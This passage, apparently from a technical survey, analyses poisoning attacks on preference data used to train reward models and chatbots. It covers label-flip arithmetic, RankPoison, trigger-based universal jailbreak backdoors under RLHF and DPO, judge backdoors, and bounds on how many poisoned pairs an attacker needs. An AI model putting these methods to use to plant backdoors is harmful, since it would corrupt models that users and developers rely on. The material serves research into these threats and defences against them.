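The simplest possible case shows how the cost of reversing a preference depends on the number of honest labels. Suppose annotators compare the same two answers, A and B, many times. A wins $w$ times and loses $l$ times. If $s$ is A's score minus B's, the Bradley–Terry loss is

$$L(s) = -\,w\log\sigma(s) \;-\; l\log\sigma(-s)$$

The loss is smallest where its slope is zero, which gives

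$$w\,\big(1-\sigma(s)\big) = l\,\sigma(s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sigma(s)=\frac{w}{w+l} \quad\text{and}\quad s=\ln\frac{w}{l}$$

The first equation says that the total pull of the wins equals the total pull of the losses.

When A has 9 wins and 1 loss against B, the fitted gap is $\ln 9 = 2.20$. One flip leaves 8 wins and 2 losses, and the gap falls to $\ln 4 = 1.39$. The model still ranks A above B, but its predicted probability that A beats B drops from 90% to 80%. With 4 wins and 1 loss, the gap is also 1.39. One flip makes the count 3 to 2, and a second makes it 2 to 3, so the fitted model ranks B above A.

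To reverse the preference, an attacker has to flip more than half the difference between wins and losses:

| Honest labels for A and B | Fitted gap | Flips needed to reverse it | Share of the set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 to 1 | 1.39 | 2 | 40% |
| 9 to 1 | 2.20 | 5 | 50% |
| 4,000 to 1,000 | 1.39 | 1,501 | 30% |
| 2,510 to 2,490 | 0.01 | 11 | 0.2% |

The sets of 5 and 5,000 labels in the first and third rows show the same preference in the same proportion. Reversing it takes two flipped labels in the smaller set and 1,501 in the larger one, where 1,500 produce only a tie. So when the clean labels bear on the same question as the poisoned ones, the number of labels an attacker must flip grows with the set. For a given split of opinion, that number is a roughly constant share of the labels, apart from rounding in very small sets.

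The last row shows the most important exception for leaderboards. A large set gives little protection if honest opinion is almost evenly divided, because the attacker only has to overcome the margin. This is how two votes out of 57,477 could decide first place on Chatbot Arena.

A small number of manipulated votes can similarly change a leaderboard. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, simulated strategic voting on about 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes. Strategic votes equal to less than 2% of that total were enough to move a model up two or three places. Models just below the top were harder to move, partly because they had been in more comparisons.

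The calculation assumes that each answer has its own score and that training finds the best fit. A neural reward model computes all its scores from the same weights, so a flipped label on one pair can change the scores of other answers. The calculation also doesn't cover poison that no clean example contradicts, such as a pair containing a trigger that appears nowhere else in the set.

### Near-certain preferences and unseen pairs

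Flipping a single label can change the scores substantially even when it is far from enough to reverse the preference. If the labels are split 50 to 50, one flip moves the fitted gap by only 0.04. If they are split 99 to 1, one flip moves it from 4.60 to 3.89. The probability changes by one percentage point in both cases, but near certainty one point corresponds to a much larger difference in score. A model uses those scores to predict preferences between answers nobody has compared.

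Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, worked out the consequences. Suppose annotators have compared A with C and C with B, but never A with B. Under the Bradley–Terry model the score gaps add up, which means that the odds multiply:

$$\frac{p_{AB}}{1-p_{AB}} = \frac{p_{AC}}{1-p_{AC}}\cdot\frac{p_{CB}}{1-p_{CB}}$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the probability that A is preferred to B. In their example, the data favor A over C 99% of the time and C over B only 2% of the time. Both A and B are far better than C, so the prediction for A against B depends on a small difference between two large gaps.

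Xu and Kankanhalli then imagine two trained models that each miss the 99% figure by about one point. The first has learned 99.99% and the second 98.01%. Both have learned the 2% correctly, and they look almost identical on their training data. For the unseen pair, the formula gives a 99.5% preference for A in the first model and 50% in the second. (The paper prints 96% for the first, which doesn't match its own equation.) Near the original values, the prediction changes about 22 times as fast as the learned preference between A and C.

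The example concerns small training errors, but it applies equally to flipped labels. Suppose A and B are never compared directly, but each is compared with C in 100 labels. A beats C 99 to 1, and B beats C 98 to 2. The fitted model then prefers A to B with a probability of 67%. Flipping one label in the comparison of A and C makes that split 98 to 2 and lowers the probability to exactly 50%. Flipping a second lowers it to 40%, so the model now prefers B. The attacker has reversed the model's preference between A and B with two flips, while the labels still favor A over C by 97 to 3. Reversing the preference for A over C would take 50 flips in total.

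Such extreme sensitivity occurs in only a small range of cases. By Xu and Kankanhalli's formula, the prediction changes more than twice as fast as the learned preference in about 7% of all possible combinations of the two probabilities, and more than ten times as fast in about 0.3%. However, real preferences aren't spread evenly over those combinations. Annotators may agree almost unanimously that a dangerous answer is worse than a safe one, and labels of that kind fall in the sensitive region more often than labels on matters of taste.

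Xu and Kankanhalli also looked for the effect in a language model, using DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. They varied how often the second beat the third, from 0 to 100% in steps of five points, and included no examples comparing the first with the third. They trained three models on each dataset and asked each one 200 times which animal it preferred. The models' preference on the unseen pair swung from near 0 to near 100% after comparatively small changes in the training data.

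Some of these swings were outside the range that the theory predicts. Xu and Kankanhalli suspect that the model's existing biases and difficulties in training caused them. A language model trained with DPO also doesn't necessarily follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and people's preferences can be circular, which no set of scores can represent. The experiment therefore supports the general warning better than it supports the exact figures.

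Xu and Kankanhalli propose asking annotators to rank three or more answers at a time. In their analysis, this makes predictions less sensitive, but the rankings cost more to collect. They argue that without such rankings, a developer must either accept the sensitivity or teach the model weaker preferences. They suggest that a model built only to suppress unsafe behavior in a narrow field might keep its near-certain preferences, while a general-purpose model might do better with weaker ones.

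## Flipped labels in a reward model's training data

An annotator usually controls only the labels in a reward model's training data, but may supply a large part of them. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) note in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* that only 70 people labelled the roughly 330,000 question-and-answer pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, an open dataset of safety judgments. Four dishonest annotators could have poisoned nearly 6% of the dataset.

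### Promoting or demoting one answer

Wu and colleagues study an attacker who can flip a limited number of labels and wants to change how the reward model scores one particular outcome. An outcome can be a chatbot's answer, a simulated robot's movement or a product review. To promote an outcome $c$, the attacker tries to maximize

$$\Pr_{x}\big[R(c) \ge R(x)\big]$$

where $x$ is an outcome drawn at random and $R$ is the reward model trained on the altered labels. To demote $c$, the attacker tries to make the same probability as small as possible. The researchers set the attacker hard tasks. The outcome to promote was the one that an honestly trained reward model scored lowest, and the outcome to demote was the one it scored highest.

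They compared two families of attack. Gradient-based attacks estimate how a small change in each label would alter the target's score, much as Huang and colleagues did for leaderboard votes, and then flip the most influential labels. This calculation is impractical for models as large as language models. Rank-by-distance attacks skip it and flip labels on pairs that closely resemble the target. Gradient-based attacks did best on simulated robots, but rank-by-distance attacks did much better on product reviews when the reward model was a neural network.

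The table shows how well the best attack promoted its target. The numbers of flipped labels follow from the size of each set.

| Task | Pairs | Share flipped | Labels flipped | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot answers | 30,000 | 0.3% | about 90 | 100% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 4,500 | 1% | 45 | 60–70% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 4,500 | 5% | 225 | 100% |
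| Product reviews, linear model | 4,500 | 10% | 450 | 100% |
| Hopper (simulated robot) | 1,250 | 10% | 125 | about 90% |
| Reacher and Walker (simulated robots) | 1,250 | 10% | 125 | just over 50% |

On Atari video games, flipping 5% of the labels brought the attack's success rate to nearly 50%. Success depended on the attacker's goal as well as the task. In Hopper, an attacker had to flip 5% of the labels to promote the worst movement with a success rate above 60%, but demoting the best movement almost always worked with 1% of the labels, or about a dozen.

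The result for chatbot safety is the most extreme, and it depends on unusually repetitive data. The dataset draws on a limited range of prompts and answers, so many pairs contain answers identical to the target. An attacker who flips the labels on those pairs can reverse much of the evidence about that answer by changing only 0.3% of the labels. The same attack might be less effective on a dataset with little repetition. Wu and colleagues ran this experiment only once because of the computation it required, whereas they ran the others five times.

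The effect carried over to a language model trained with the poisoned reward model. The trained model gave a randomly chosen target answer less than 1% of the time with clean labels, 93% of the time with 1% of the labels flipped, and 99% of the time with 5% flipped. These figures aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because a random target is easier to promote than the worst one.

The attacks would also be hard to notice. The reward models' accuracy on test pairs fell only slightly in most cases, and Wu and colleagues argue that even a drop of more than ten points might not arouse suspicion, because honest annotators disagree so often. On the robot and Atari data, attacks became less successful as the share of the data the attacker could see and alter shrank, but the decline was fairly gradual. None of the existing defences the researchers tried worked consistently.

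### Making every answer longer

An annotator may want to give the model a general habit instead of favoring one answer. *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested an early attack of this kind, called RankPoison. Because providers often charge by length, the attack aimed to make a chatbot's answers longer without making them noticeably less safe. The researchers flipped 5% of the safety labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, choosing pairs where a flip would favor length but have little effect on safety. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and used it to train LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta.

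The model poisoned with RankPoison gave a longer answer than a cleanly trained one on 73.10% of test prompts, and its average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. When the researchers instead flipped a random selection of the labels whose reversal would favor longer answers, the figure was 57.09%. The random flips also raised the share of harmful answers more, from 7.4% to 13.7%, compared with 9.9% under RankPoison.

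The first version of the paper, *On the Exploitability of Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, gives more detail on a backdoor version of the attack. An annotator can't insert a trigger, so the researchers used a common question word that already appeared in many prompts. The poisoned model gave longer answers on 70.15% of prompts with that word and 54.37% of those without it. Average length rose by 24% with the trigger and by 14% without it, so the attack also affected prompts that lacked the trigger. Harmful answers to those prompts rose from 8.5% to 14.3%, which a developer's ordinary safety tests might detect.

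RankPoison needed far more flipped labels than the attack on a single chatbot answer. With 1% of the labels flipped, fewer than half of the poisoned model's answers were longer than the clean model's. Wang and colleagues put the minimum for success at 3%, which is about 10,000 labels in a set of 330,000 pairs. Wu and colleagues needed about 90 in a smaller set of the same kind.

The breadth of the goal probably explains much of the difference. Almost every pair contains a longer and a shorter answer, so very many honest labels affect what the reward model learns about length. Relatively few labels concern any one answer, and an attacker who wants to promote that answer only has to overcome those. Flipping one label in twenty raised the share of test pairs in which the reward model preferred the longer answer from 41.5% to 50.2%, which removed its slight preference for short answers without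 giving it a clear preference for long ones.

RankPoison also requires more knowledge than most annotators have. It selects labels to flip from across the whole dataset, using a cleanly trained reward model to predict which flips will do little harm to safety. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model would be hard to obtain in practice.

### The cheapest set of flips

These experiments show what particular attacks cost, but a better attack might cost less. Kusaka and colleagues therefore look for the smallest number of flips that would produce a given reward model. They start with a common design, in which a language model turns each prompt and answer into a list of $n$ numbers, called features, and a final layer combines them into a score:

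$$r(x,y) = u\cdot f(x,y)$$

Here $f(x,y)$ is the list of features, and $u$ is a list of $n$ weights. In the simplest case, the features are fixed and training adjusts only $u$.

Suppose there are $N$ pairs. For pair $i$, let $d_i$ be the first answer's features minus the second's, and let $q_i$ be the share of annotators who prefer the first answer. If each pair has only one annotator, $q_i$ is either 0 or 1. The Bradley–Terry loss is smallest when

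$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i\,d_i \;=\; \sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(u\cdot d_i)\,d_i$$

This is the same balance between wins and losses that determined the gap between two answers on a leaderboard, except that it must now hold for each of the $n$ features. The labels appear only on the left side of the equation, where they add up to $n$ totals, so any two sets of labels with the same totals produce the same reward model.

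An attacker can use this to replace an expensive attack with a cheaper one. Let $q^O$ be the honest labels and $q^A$ the labels after some existing attack. The attacker looks for the smallest changes $\delta$ that lead to the same totals:

$$\min_{\delta}\;\sum_i |\delta_i| \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_i \delta_i\,d_i = \sum_i (q^A_i - q^O_i)\,d_i, \qquad 0\le q^O_i+\delta_i\le 1$$

With one annotator per pair, the sum being minimized is the number of flips. The equation keeps the totals the same as in the original attack, and the last condition keeps every share between 0 and 1.

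This is a convex minimization problem. If two solutions satisfy the conditions, any weighted average of them does too, and its objective value is no higher than the same weighted average of their objective values. So a solution that small changes can't improve is the best overall, and standard software can find it even with many thousands of labels.

An attacker can sometimes produce the same reward model with fewer flipped labels. Suppose the model has a single feature, and the original attack flips three labels, each on a pair where the preferred answer is ahead by 1 on that feature. Flipping one label on a pair where the preferred answer is ahead by 3 changes the feature's total by the same amount, so it produces exactly the same reward model. A replacement attack has to match one total per feature, so each additional feature adds a constraint, while each additional pair gives the attacker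 another label to choose from. The attacker is therefore likely to need fewer flips when the pairs greatly outnumber the features. In tests on random data, Kusaka and colleagues began to see such reductions when there were about five times as many pairs as features.

If no pair's feature differences are a linear combination of the others', only the original attack gives the required totals. A personal set of five or ten pairs usually meets this condition, because language models have thousands of features. The attacker then can't produce the same reward model with fewer flips, but the original attack on so small a set may need only one or two.

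### What the bounds guarantee

Kusaka and colleagues also derive limits on the minimum cost without solving the whole problem. Let $a = q^A - q^O$ be the changes in the original attack, and let $Pa$ be what remains of $a$ after removing the part that cancels out in the $n$ totals. In mathematical terms, $P$ projects $a$ onto the space spanned by the features. If cost means the number of flips, the lower bound is

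$$\text{minimum cost} \;\ge\; \frac{\sum_i (Pa)_i^2}{\max_i |(Pa)_i|}$$

An attacker who can't flip this many labels can't produce exactly the reward model they intended. They may still come close, so the bound doesn't guarantee that a developer is safe from a similar attack.

The upper bound is a cost that is always sufficient. It is derived by blending $Pa$ with the original attack, because $Pa$ alone may require a share below 0 or above 1. When every pair has one yes-or-no label, the bound generally equals the cost of the original attack, so it doesn't guarantee a saving. The evidence for savings with real labels therefore comes from experiments.

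In those experiments, Kusaka and colleagues started with RankPoison attacks that flipped 5% of the labels, then used the optimization to reduce the number of flips. They trained whole language models with DPO, whereas the theory assumes fixed features. One dataset was a version of PKU-SafeRLHF with 73,907 pairs. The other was HH-RLHF, a collection of judgments about helpful and harmless answers, with 160,800 pairs. The last two columns show how much longer the poisoned model's answers were, on average, than a cleanly trained model's.

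| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Flips saved | Added length, original attack | Added length, fewer flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8.2% | 25% | 37% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 10.6% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13.4% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20.0% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 29.8% | 108% | 87% |
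| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30.4% | 55% | 27% |

The savings increase with the number of pairs per feature in every row, as the theory predicts. There were no savings on a third dataset, which had 3,820 pairs. After the researchers set aside a fifth of them for testing, it had slightly fewer training pairs than the smallest model had features.

Attacks that used fewer flips didn't always work as well. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, an attack with 30% fewer flips added only half as much length. The results for the Llama models on that dataset varied too much between runs to show whether using fewer flips weakened the attack. Even the largest reduction, from about 8,000 flips to about 5,600, left a big attack.

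### From shares to actual flips

In the theory, the attacker can change a label by any fraction, such as 0.3 of a flip, but a real annotator with one label per pair can only flip it or leave it alone. Kusaka and colleagues therefore round the solution to whole flips, so the totals no longer match exactly. On large random datasets with one label per pair, the resulting error in the model's predicted preferences was about a tenth of the change the attack caused. The error was smaller when each pair had several annotators, because the share who preferred each response could take more values.

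The theory also assumes that the attacker can see the whole labelled dataset and that training finds the best possible fit. If the features change during training, several reward models may fit the labels equally well, and the attacker can't be sure which one the developer will get. But changing features may also let the attacker succeed with fewer flips. Kusaka and colleagues show that the minimum number of flips is then no higher than with fixed features, if the attacker knows which features the target reward model would use and the attack counts as successful when the target is one of the best fits. This may help explain why Wu and colleagues needed twice as many flips for full success against a linear model of product reviews as against a neural network, although their experiment wasn't designed to test it.

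*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) analyzes whole label flips for DPO on a simplified language model with fixed features. As with a leaderboard vote, flipping a given pair's label changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned. The attacker has to choose flips whose effects add up to the change that would make the target model the best fit.

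A label can't be partly flipped, so the attacker has to find a set of flips whose effects add up to the exact total needed for every feature at once. Deciding whether such a set exists is NP-hard in general, so no known method can solve every case quickly. Yang and colleagues developed two approximate methods, and in their tests success depended heavily on how the pairs' features related to one another. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) uses one of these methods to create attacks for testing defences. Its attacker can settle for a model partway to the target, because a fixed number of flips may not reach it.

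Yang and colleagues also prove a simple lower bound on the number of flips $K$:

$$K \;\ge\; \frac{\lVert g\rVert}{2\beta}$$

Here $g$ is the total pull of the honest data away from the target model, measured at the target. With features scaled to a length of at most 1, one flip can counter at most $2\beta$ of that pull. Because $g$ sums over all the pairs, it grows in proportion to the set's size when new honest pairs oppose the target as strongly as the old ones. The number of flips needed then grows too, as it did when annotators compared the same two answers many times. If the new pairs are unrelated to the target, $g$ barely grows, and the bound stays low however large the set becomes.

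### A judge that favors the attacker's model

Developers also train language models as judges that write out a grade for an answer or choose the better of two. In *BADJUDGE*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who wants a judge to favor the attacker's own chatbot. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B, an open model, on 100,000 examples of answers graded from 1 to 5. In 1% of the examples, they inserted a rare word as a trigger and set the grade to 5. They also trained the attacker's chatbot to include the trigger in every answer. The chatbot's average grade on 80 test prompts rose from 1.4 to 4.6, and it received the top grade 81% of the time.

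This attacker has far more control than an annotator who can only flip labels. They can edit the answers, set the grades, choose which examples to poison and control the chatbot under evaluation. Tong and colleagues call this full access and concede that it is impractical in most settings. It might arise if someone inside a company carried out sabotage, or if a developer downloaded a judge that someone else had poisoned.

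The researchers also tested attackers with less access. In the table, 10% of the examples are poisoned and the trigger is a rare word.

| What the attacker controls | Average grade before | Average grade after | Top grades after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.31 | 2.33 | 1% |
| Text and grades, in a random part of the set | 1.35 | 2.96 | 25% |
| Text, grades and choice of examples | 1.51 | 4.90 | 94% |

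Tong and colleagues call the middle row a malicious annotator, but their annotator can write text as well as grade it. This attacker did much better when the trigger was a style of writing instead of a rare word, raising the average grade from 2.38 to 4.62. However, the judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers fell from 42.5% to 23.8%, which could reveal the attack. The middle level of access did not help against a judge that chose between two answers. That judge preferred the attacker's chatbot 27.5% of the time before the attack and 25% afterwards, whereas full access raised the rate from 22.5% to 95%.

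An annotator who can only flip labels would need a trigger that already appears in the data, like the question word in RankPoison. If they didn't control the chatbot, they also couldn't be sure the trigger would reach the judge.

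## Hidden triggers in preference data under RLHF and DPO

An annotator who both writes the prompts and judges the answers can plant any trigger they like. For HH-RLHF, a single annotator chose each prompt and ranked the two answers. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) studied how a dishonest annotator could exploit this. The annotator requests something harmful, adds the trigger to the end of the prompt, and marks the more harmful answer as better, without writing either answer. The goal is a universal backdoor, which makes the finished chatbot comply with any harmful request containing the trigger, even on subjects that no poisoned example covered.

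The researchers simulated the attack on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, which has about 42,500 pairs. They first trained reward models based on LLaMA-2 with 7 billion and 13 billion weights. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each reward model scored the safer answer higher.

| Share poisoned | Pairs poisoned | 7B, ordinary prompts | 7B, with trigger | 13B, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
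| None | 0 | 73.1 | 73.3 | 76.3 |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5 | 42.5 | 45.1 |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6 | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1 | 38.2 | 29.5 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0 | 30.4 | 31.4 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4 | 28.2 | 28.7 |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1 | 27.2 | 28.4 |

A reward model that is about 74% accurate without the trigger would score about 26% if the trigger reversed all its judgments. With 212 poisoned pairs, the trigger already lowered the smaller model's accuracy about two thirds of the way to 26%, and accuracy on ordinary prompts didn't fall. Six other triggers, including one a single token long, worked about as well.

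### Why PPO needs more poison

Changing the chatbot took about ten times as much poisoned data as changing the reward model. Rando and Tramèr used PPO to train LLaMA-2 chatbots of both sizes against the smaller poisoned reward models. They gave each chatbot 224 test prompts with and without the trigger, and a clean reward model scored the answers. With 4% of the pairs poisoned, the chatbot still behaved safely, even though the reward model's judgments were almost completely reversed. The backdoor appeared only at 5%, and it was stronger at 10%.

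The difference arises because the attacker controls less during PPO than during reward model training. Every poisoned pair used to train the reward model contains a more harmful answer labeled as the better one. During PPO, the attacker supplies only prompts and the chatbot writes the answers, so the poisoned reward model can reward a harmful answer only if the chatbot happens to write one. A chatbot that already refuses almost every harmful request rarely writes one. Even when it does, the reward has to outweigh the penalty for moving away from the reference model.

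More poison helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgments and by putting the trigger in more of the prompts the chatbot trains on. The second effect depends on the developer using the same prompts for reward model training and PPO, which Rando and Tramèr assume. If a developer collected new prompts for PPO, the chatbot might never see the trigger during training. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF is robust to poison because it already has to handle disagreement among honest annotators.

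The attack worked with 3% of the pairs, about 1,280, when it was limited to a single harmful topic or when PPO training went through the prompts twice. The single-topic attack had little effect on other topics. Two passes at 3% include more triggered prompts than one pass at 5%, but they produced a weaker backdoor. Rando and Tramèr take this to suggest that the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of triggered prompts in the chatbot's training. However, the reward model was also less corrupted at 3%, so the comparison doesn't isolate the share's effect on PPO.

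Rando and Tramèr's chatbots were also exposed to the poison before the reward model and PPO stages, when each model was fine-tuned on the answers marked better, including those in the poisoned pairs. This fine-tuning alone did not create a universal backdoor, even at a 10% poisoning rate. Rando and Tramèr report that the full attack also works when the fine-tuning data is clean, although a later study discussed below got a different result.

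### Adding pairs to a public dataset

In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested an attack that adds new preference pairs to a public dataset so that the model will mention a particular company, organization or group more often, in either a favorable or an unfavorable light. The attack uses no artificial trigger. Another language model writes the poisoned answers by making small changes to answers that people had preferred, so they look much like the originals.

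The table shows how often the reward model scored an answer with the wanted mention above the answer that people had originally preferred.

| Dataset | Original pairs | Pairs added | Clean reward model | Poisoned reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Human Preferences, from Reddit | 349,000 | 3,500 (1%) | 64.7% | 89.8% |
| HH-RLHF, helpfulness part | 44,000 | 2,000 (4.6%) | 22.2% | 87.8% |

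As in the work on universal backdoors, accuracy on ordinary pairs didn't change, staying at about 72% on one dataset and 73% on the other.

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained the chatbot with Best-of-N instead of PPO. In this method, the chatbot writes 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer fine-tunes the chatbot on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. They ran three rounds. In most experiments, a single round at least doubled the frequency of the mentions the attacker wanted, and later rounds generally increased it further.

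Best-of-N can only amplify something the chatbot already does occasionally. Suppose 1% of its answers contain the mention the attacker wants. The chance that at least one of 32 answers contains it is then $1-0.99^{32}$, or about 28%, and a poisoned reward model is likely to pick that answer. If only one answer in 10,000 contains the mention, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

The attack also raised that starting rate, because the developer in these experiments fine-tuned the chatbot on the preferred answers before Best-of-N began. The poisoned data therefore affected both the chatbot and the reward model. On the Reddit data, 2,000 poisoned answers made up about 5% of the fine-tuning set, although the poisoned pairs were only 1% of the preference set. When Baumgärtner and colleagues used separate data for the reward model and the chatbot, the attack was less effective.

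### Poisoning DPO directly

DPO might need less poison than PPO because the chatbot doesn't have to discover the harmful behavior for itself. *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough to create a backdoor under DPO, compared with at least 4% under PPO.

The researchers used the same 42,537 pairs from HH-RLHF and three open models with about 7 billion weights each. As before, each poisoned pair had a trigger added to the prompt and its label reversed. They either chose the pairs to poison at random or selected the most influential ones using a model they had trained on the clean data. They used GPT-4 to rate the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the average ratings for Llama 2 7B after five passes through the data.

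| Share poisoned | Pairs poisoned | Random choice | Selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 43 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.5% | about 212 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| 1% | about 425 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

By this measure, 212 selected pairs did as much harm as 1,700 random ones. A clean reward model, used as a second judge, rated the selected pairs' effect as somewhat smaller. The effect took time to develop. After two passes, the average rating was 2.1 with 212 selected pairs and 2.0 with 212 random ones. Selection made no difference at the lowest dose, about 43 pairs.

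The headline comparison with PPO overstates how much of the difference is due to DPO. When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed 4% to 5% of pairs to be poisoned, about the same as PPO. Rando and Tramèr also ran PPO for only one pass in most of their tests, while the DPO models had up to five. Choosing which pairs to poison does seem to help more under DPO, since Rando and Tramèr gained little when they poisoned the pairs with the largest difference in harmfulness. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO's two stages of learning protect it from such selective attacks.

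To select pairs, the attacker also needs the clean dataset and a copy of the model that the developer will train, which is much more access than an ordinary annotator has. A substitute model may not be good enough, because the most influential pairs differ between models. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their most influential 0.5% of pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either.

Backdoors also became stronger when the developer trained for more passes through the data or used a lower $\beta$, which lets the model move further from the reference model. The trigger greatly reduced the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. Without one, an attacker who chose which labels to flip still had to flip about a quarter of the dataset to match the effect of flipping half at random. As in a few-shot prompt, clean examples without the trigger do little to counter the backdoor.

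*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, October 2026) extended DPO poisoning to models that read images. The attack changes the images imperceptibly and leaves every label correct, and it reached up to 98% success with 2% of pairs poisoned.

### How the effect grows with the share

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 open models trained with DPO. In one attack, the researchers poisoned 3% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs, or about 4,800, so that a trigger would make a model mention a particular company, politician or political issue. Averaged over four targets, the mention rate rose by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B and by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. Larger models were more vulnerable in some families and less so in others.

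Results also varied widely within a single model. In Llama-2-7B, the same share of poison raised mentions of Tesla by 4 points and mentions of Trump by 96. In Llama-3-8B, the increase in mentions of Tesla ranged from 5 to 97 points depending only on the trigger. Triggers that looked out of place in the prompt tended to work best, which may help anyone reading through the data to spot them.

To see how the dose affects the outcome, Fu and colleagues varied the share of poison from 0.01% to 5% and fitted an equation of the form

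$$\ln f = a\,r + b$$

where $f$ is the frequency of the wanted mention and $r$ is the poisoned share. For Tesla in Llama-3-8B, the fitted values were $a = 143.37$ and $b = -7.41$. Each additional percentage point of poison, about 1,600 pairs, therefore multiplies the frequency by $e^{1.43}$, or roughly 4.2. The table shows what this equation predicts.

| Share poisoned | Pairs poisoned | Predicted frequency |
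|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.06% |
| 0.1% | about 160 | 0.07% |
| 1% | about 1,600 | 0.25% |
| 3% | about 4,800 | 4.5% |
| 5% | about 8,000 | 79% |

Fu and colleagues conclude from this relation that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model's behavior. But the equation implies that the first 160 poisoned pairs do almost nothing and that most of the effect comes from the last few thousand. The relation can't hold at every share either. For mentions of Trump in the same model, the equation predicts a frequency above 100% once the share passes 2.7%. That was the loosest of the six fits, with an $R^2$ of 0.71, compared with 0.89 to 0.99 for the others. ($R^2$ measures how closely the data follow the line, with 1 being a perfect fit.)

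A second attack came closer to changing a model's values. Its trigger was meant to make answers worse in one respect, such as helpfulness or honesty, without affecting untriggered answers. Poisoning 5% of the pairs in another dataset, UltraFeedback (3,098 of 61,966), lowered an automated grader's helpfulness scores by 21 to 58 points. Honesty scores fell much less, by under 12 points in every model.

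Some models also responded to triggers that the attacker had never used. In one test, every training prompt stated a year, which was 2022 or 2023 in clean prompts and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned prompts, which made up 3% of the data. Llama-3-8B scored about 63 for helpfulness when a test prompt stated a year from 2020 to 2023, and about 27 for 2024 and 2025. It scored 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027, although neither year appeared in training. The model had apparently learned to respond to later years in general, not just the two in the poisoned prompts.

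### Alternatives to the DPO objective

DPO's loss always rewards a wider gap between the better and the worse answer, which can lead a model to overfit its training pairs. IPO, an alternative, trains toward a fixed gap. Fu and colleagues compared DPO with IPO and three other methods on Llama-2-7B, using attacks on helpfulness and harmlessness. The table gives the average drop in score when the trigger was present and the average change when it was absent, both relative to a clean model.

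| Method | Drop with trigger | Change without trigger |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 30.0 | 6.5 |
| SLiC-HF | 28.4 | 4.6 |
| rDPO | 28.6 | 4.9 |
| SimPO | 27.6 | 4.3 |
| IPO | 22.7 | 11.6 |

IPO reduced the damage by about a quarter, which still leaves a large backdoor. The poisoned IPO model also behaved less like a clean model on ordinary prompts. That could make the attack easier to notice, but users who never type the trigger would also be affected more.

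rDPO reduced the drop by less than 2 points, even though it was designed to handle mislabelled pairs. This is probably because the attacker's errors aren't random. Every pair with the trigger has a reversed label, so the labels on those pairs are consistent with one another.

### What a proof can say about the number of pairs

These figures come from particular attacks, and a cleverer attacker might need fewer pairs. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, derive mathematical limits on how many pairs an attacker needs. Their attacker adds pairs without changing the existing ones, aiming to make the trained model behave almost exactly like a chosen target.

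The analysis assumes a powerful attacker who knows the training method and the existing data and who can find, for any difference in features, two answers that differ in exactly that way. In its simplified models, the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the work by Kusaka and colleagues, and the language model has a similarly simple form. The analysis also assumes that each stage of training finds the best possible solution to its objective.

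The case with no clean data shows where the limits come from. Suppose the attacker wants the reward model to have weights $\omega$. Let $d_i$ be the features of the answer marked better in pair $i$ minus those of the answer marked worse. Training minimizes the total Bradley–Terry loss plus a penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\omega\rVert^2$ that discourages large weights. At the minimum, the pull of the pairs must balance the pull of the penalty:

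$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{d_i}{1+e^{\,\omega\cdot d_i}} = \lambda\,\omega$$

Multiplying both sides by $\omega$ and writing $x_i = \omega\cdot d_i$ gives

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{x_i}{1+e^{x_i}} = \lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2$$

The fraction on the left never exceeds a constant $\xi \approx 0.28$. It is small when the two answers are nearly alike or when the model already ranks them with great confidence. The attacker therefore needs at least $\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2/\xi$ pairs. Nika and colleagues show that this number, rounded up, is also enough, and that all the pairs can be identical.

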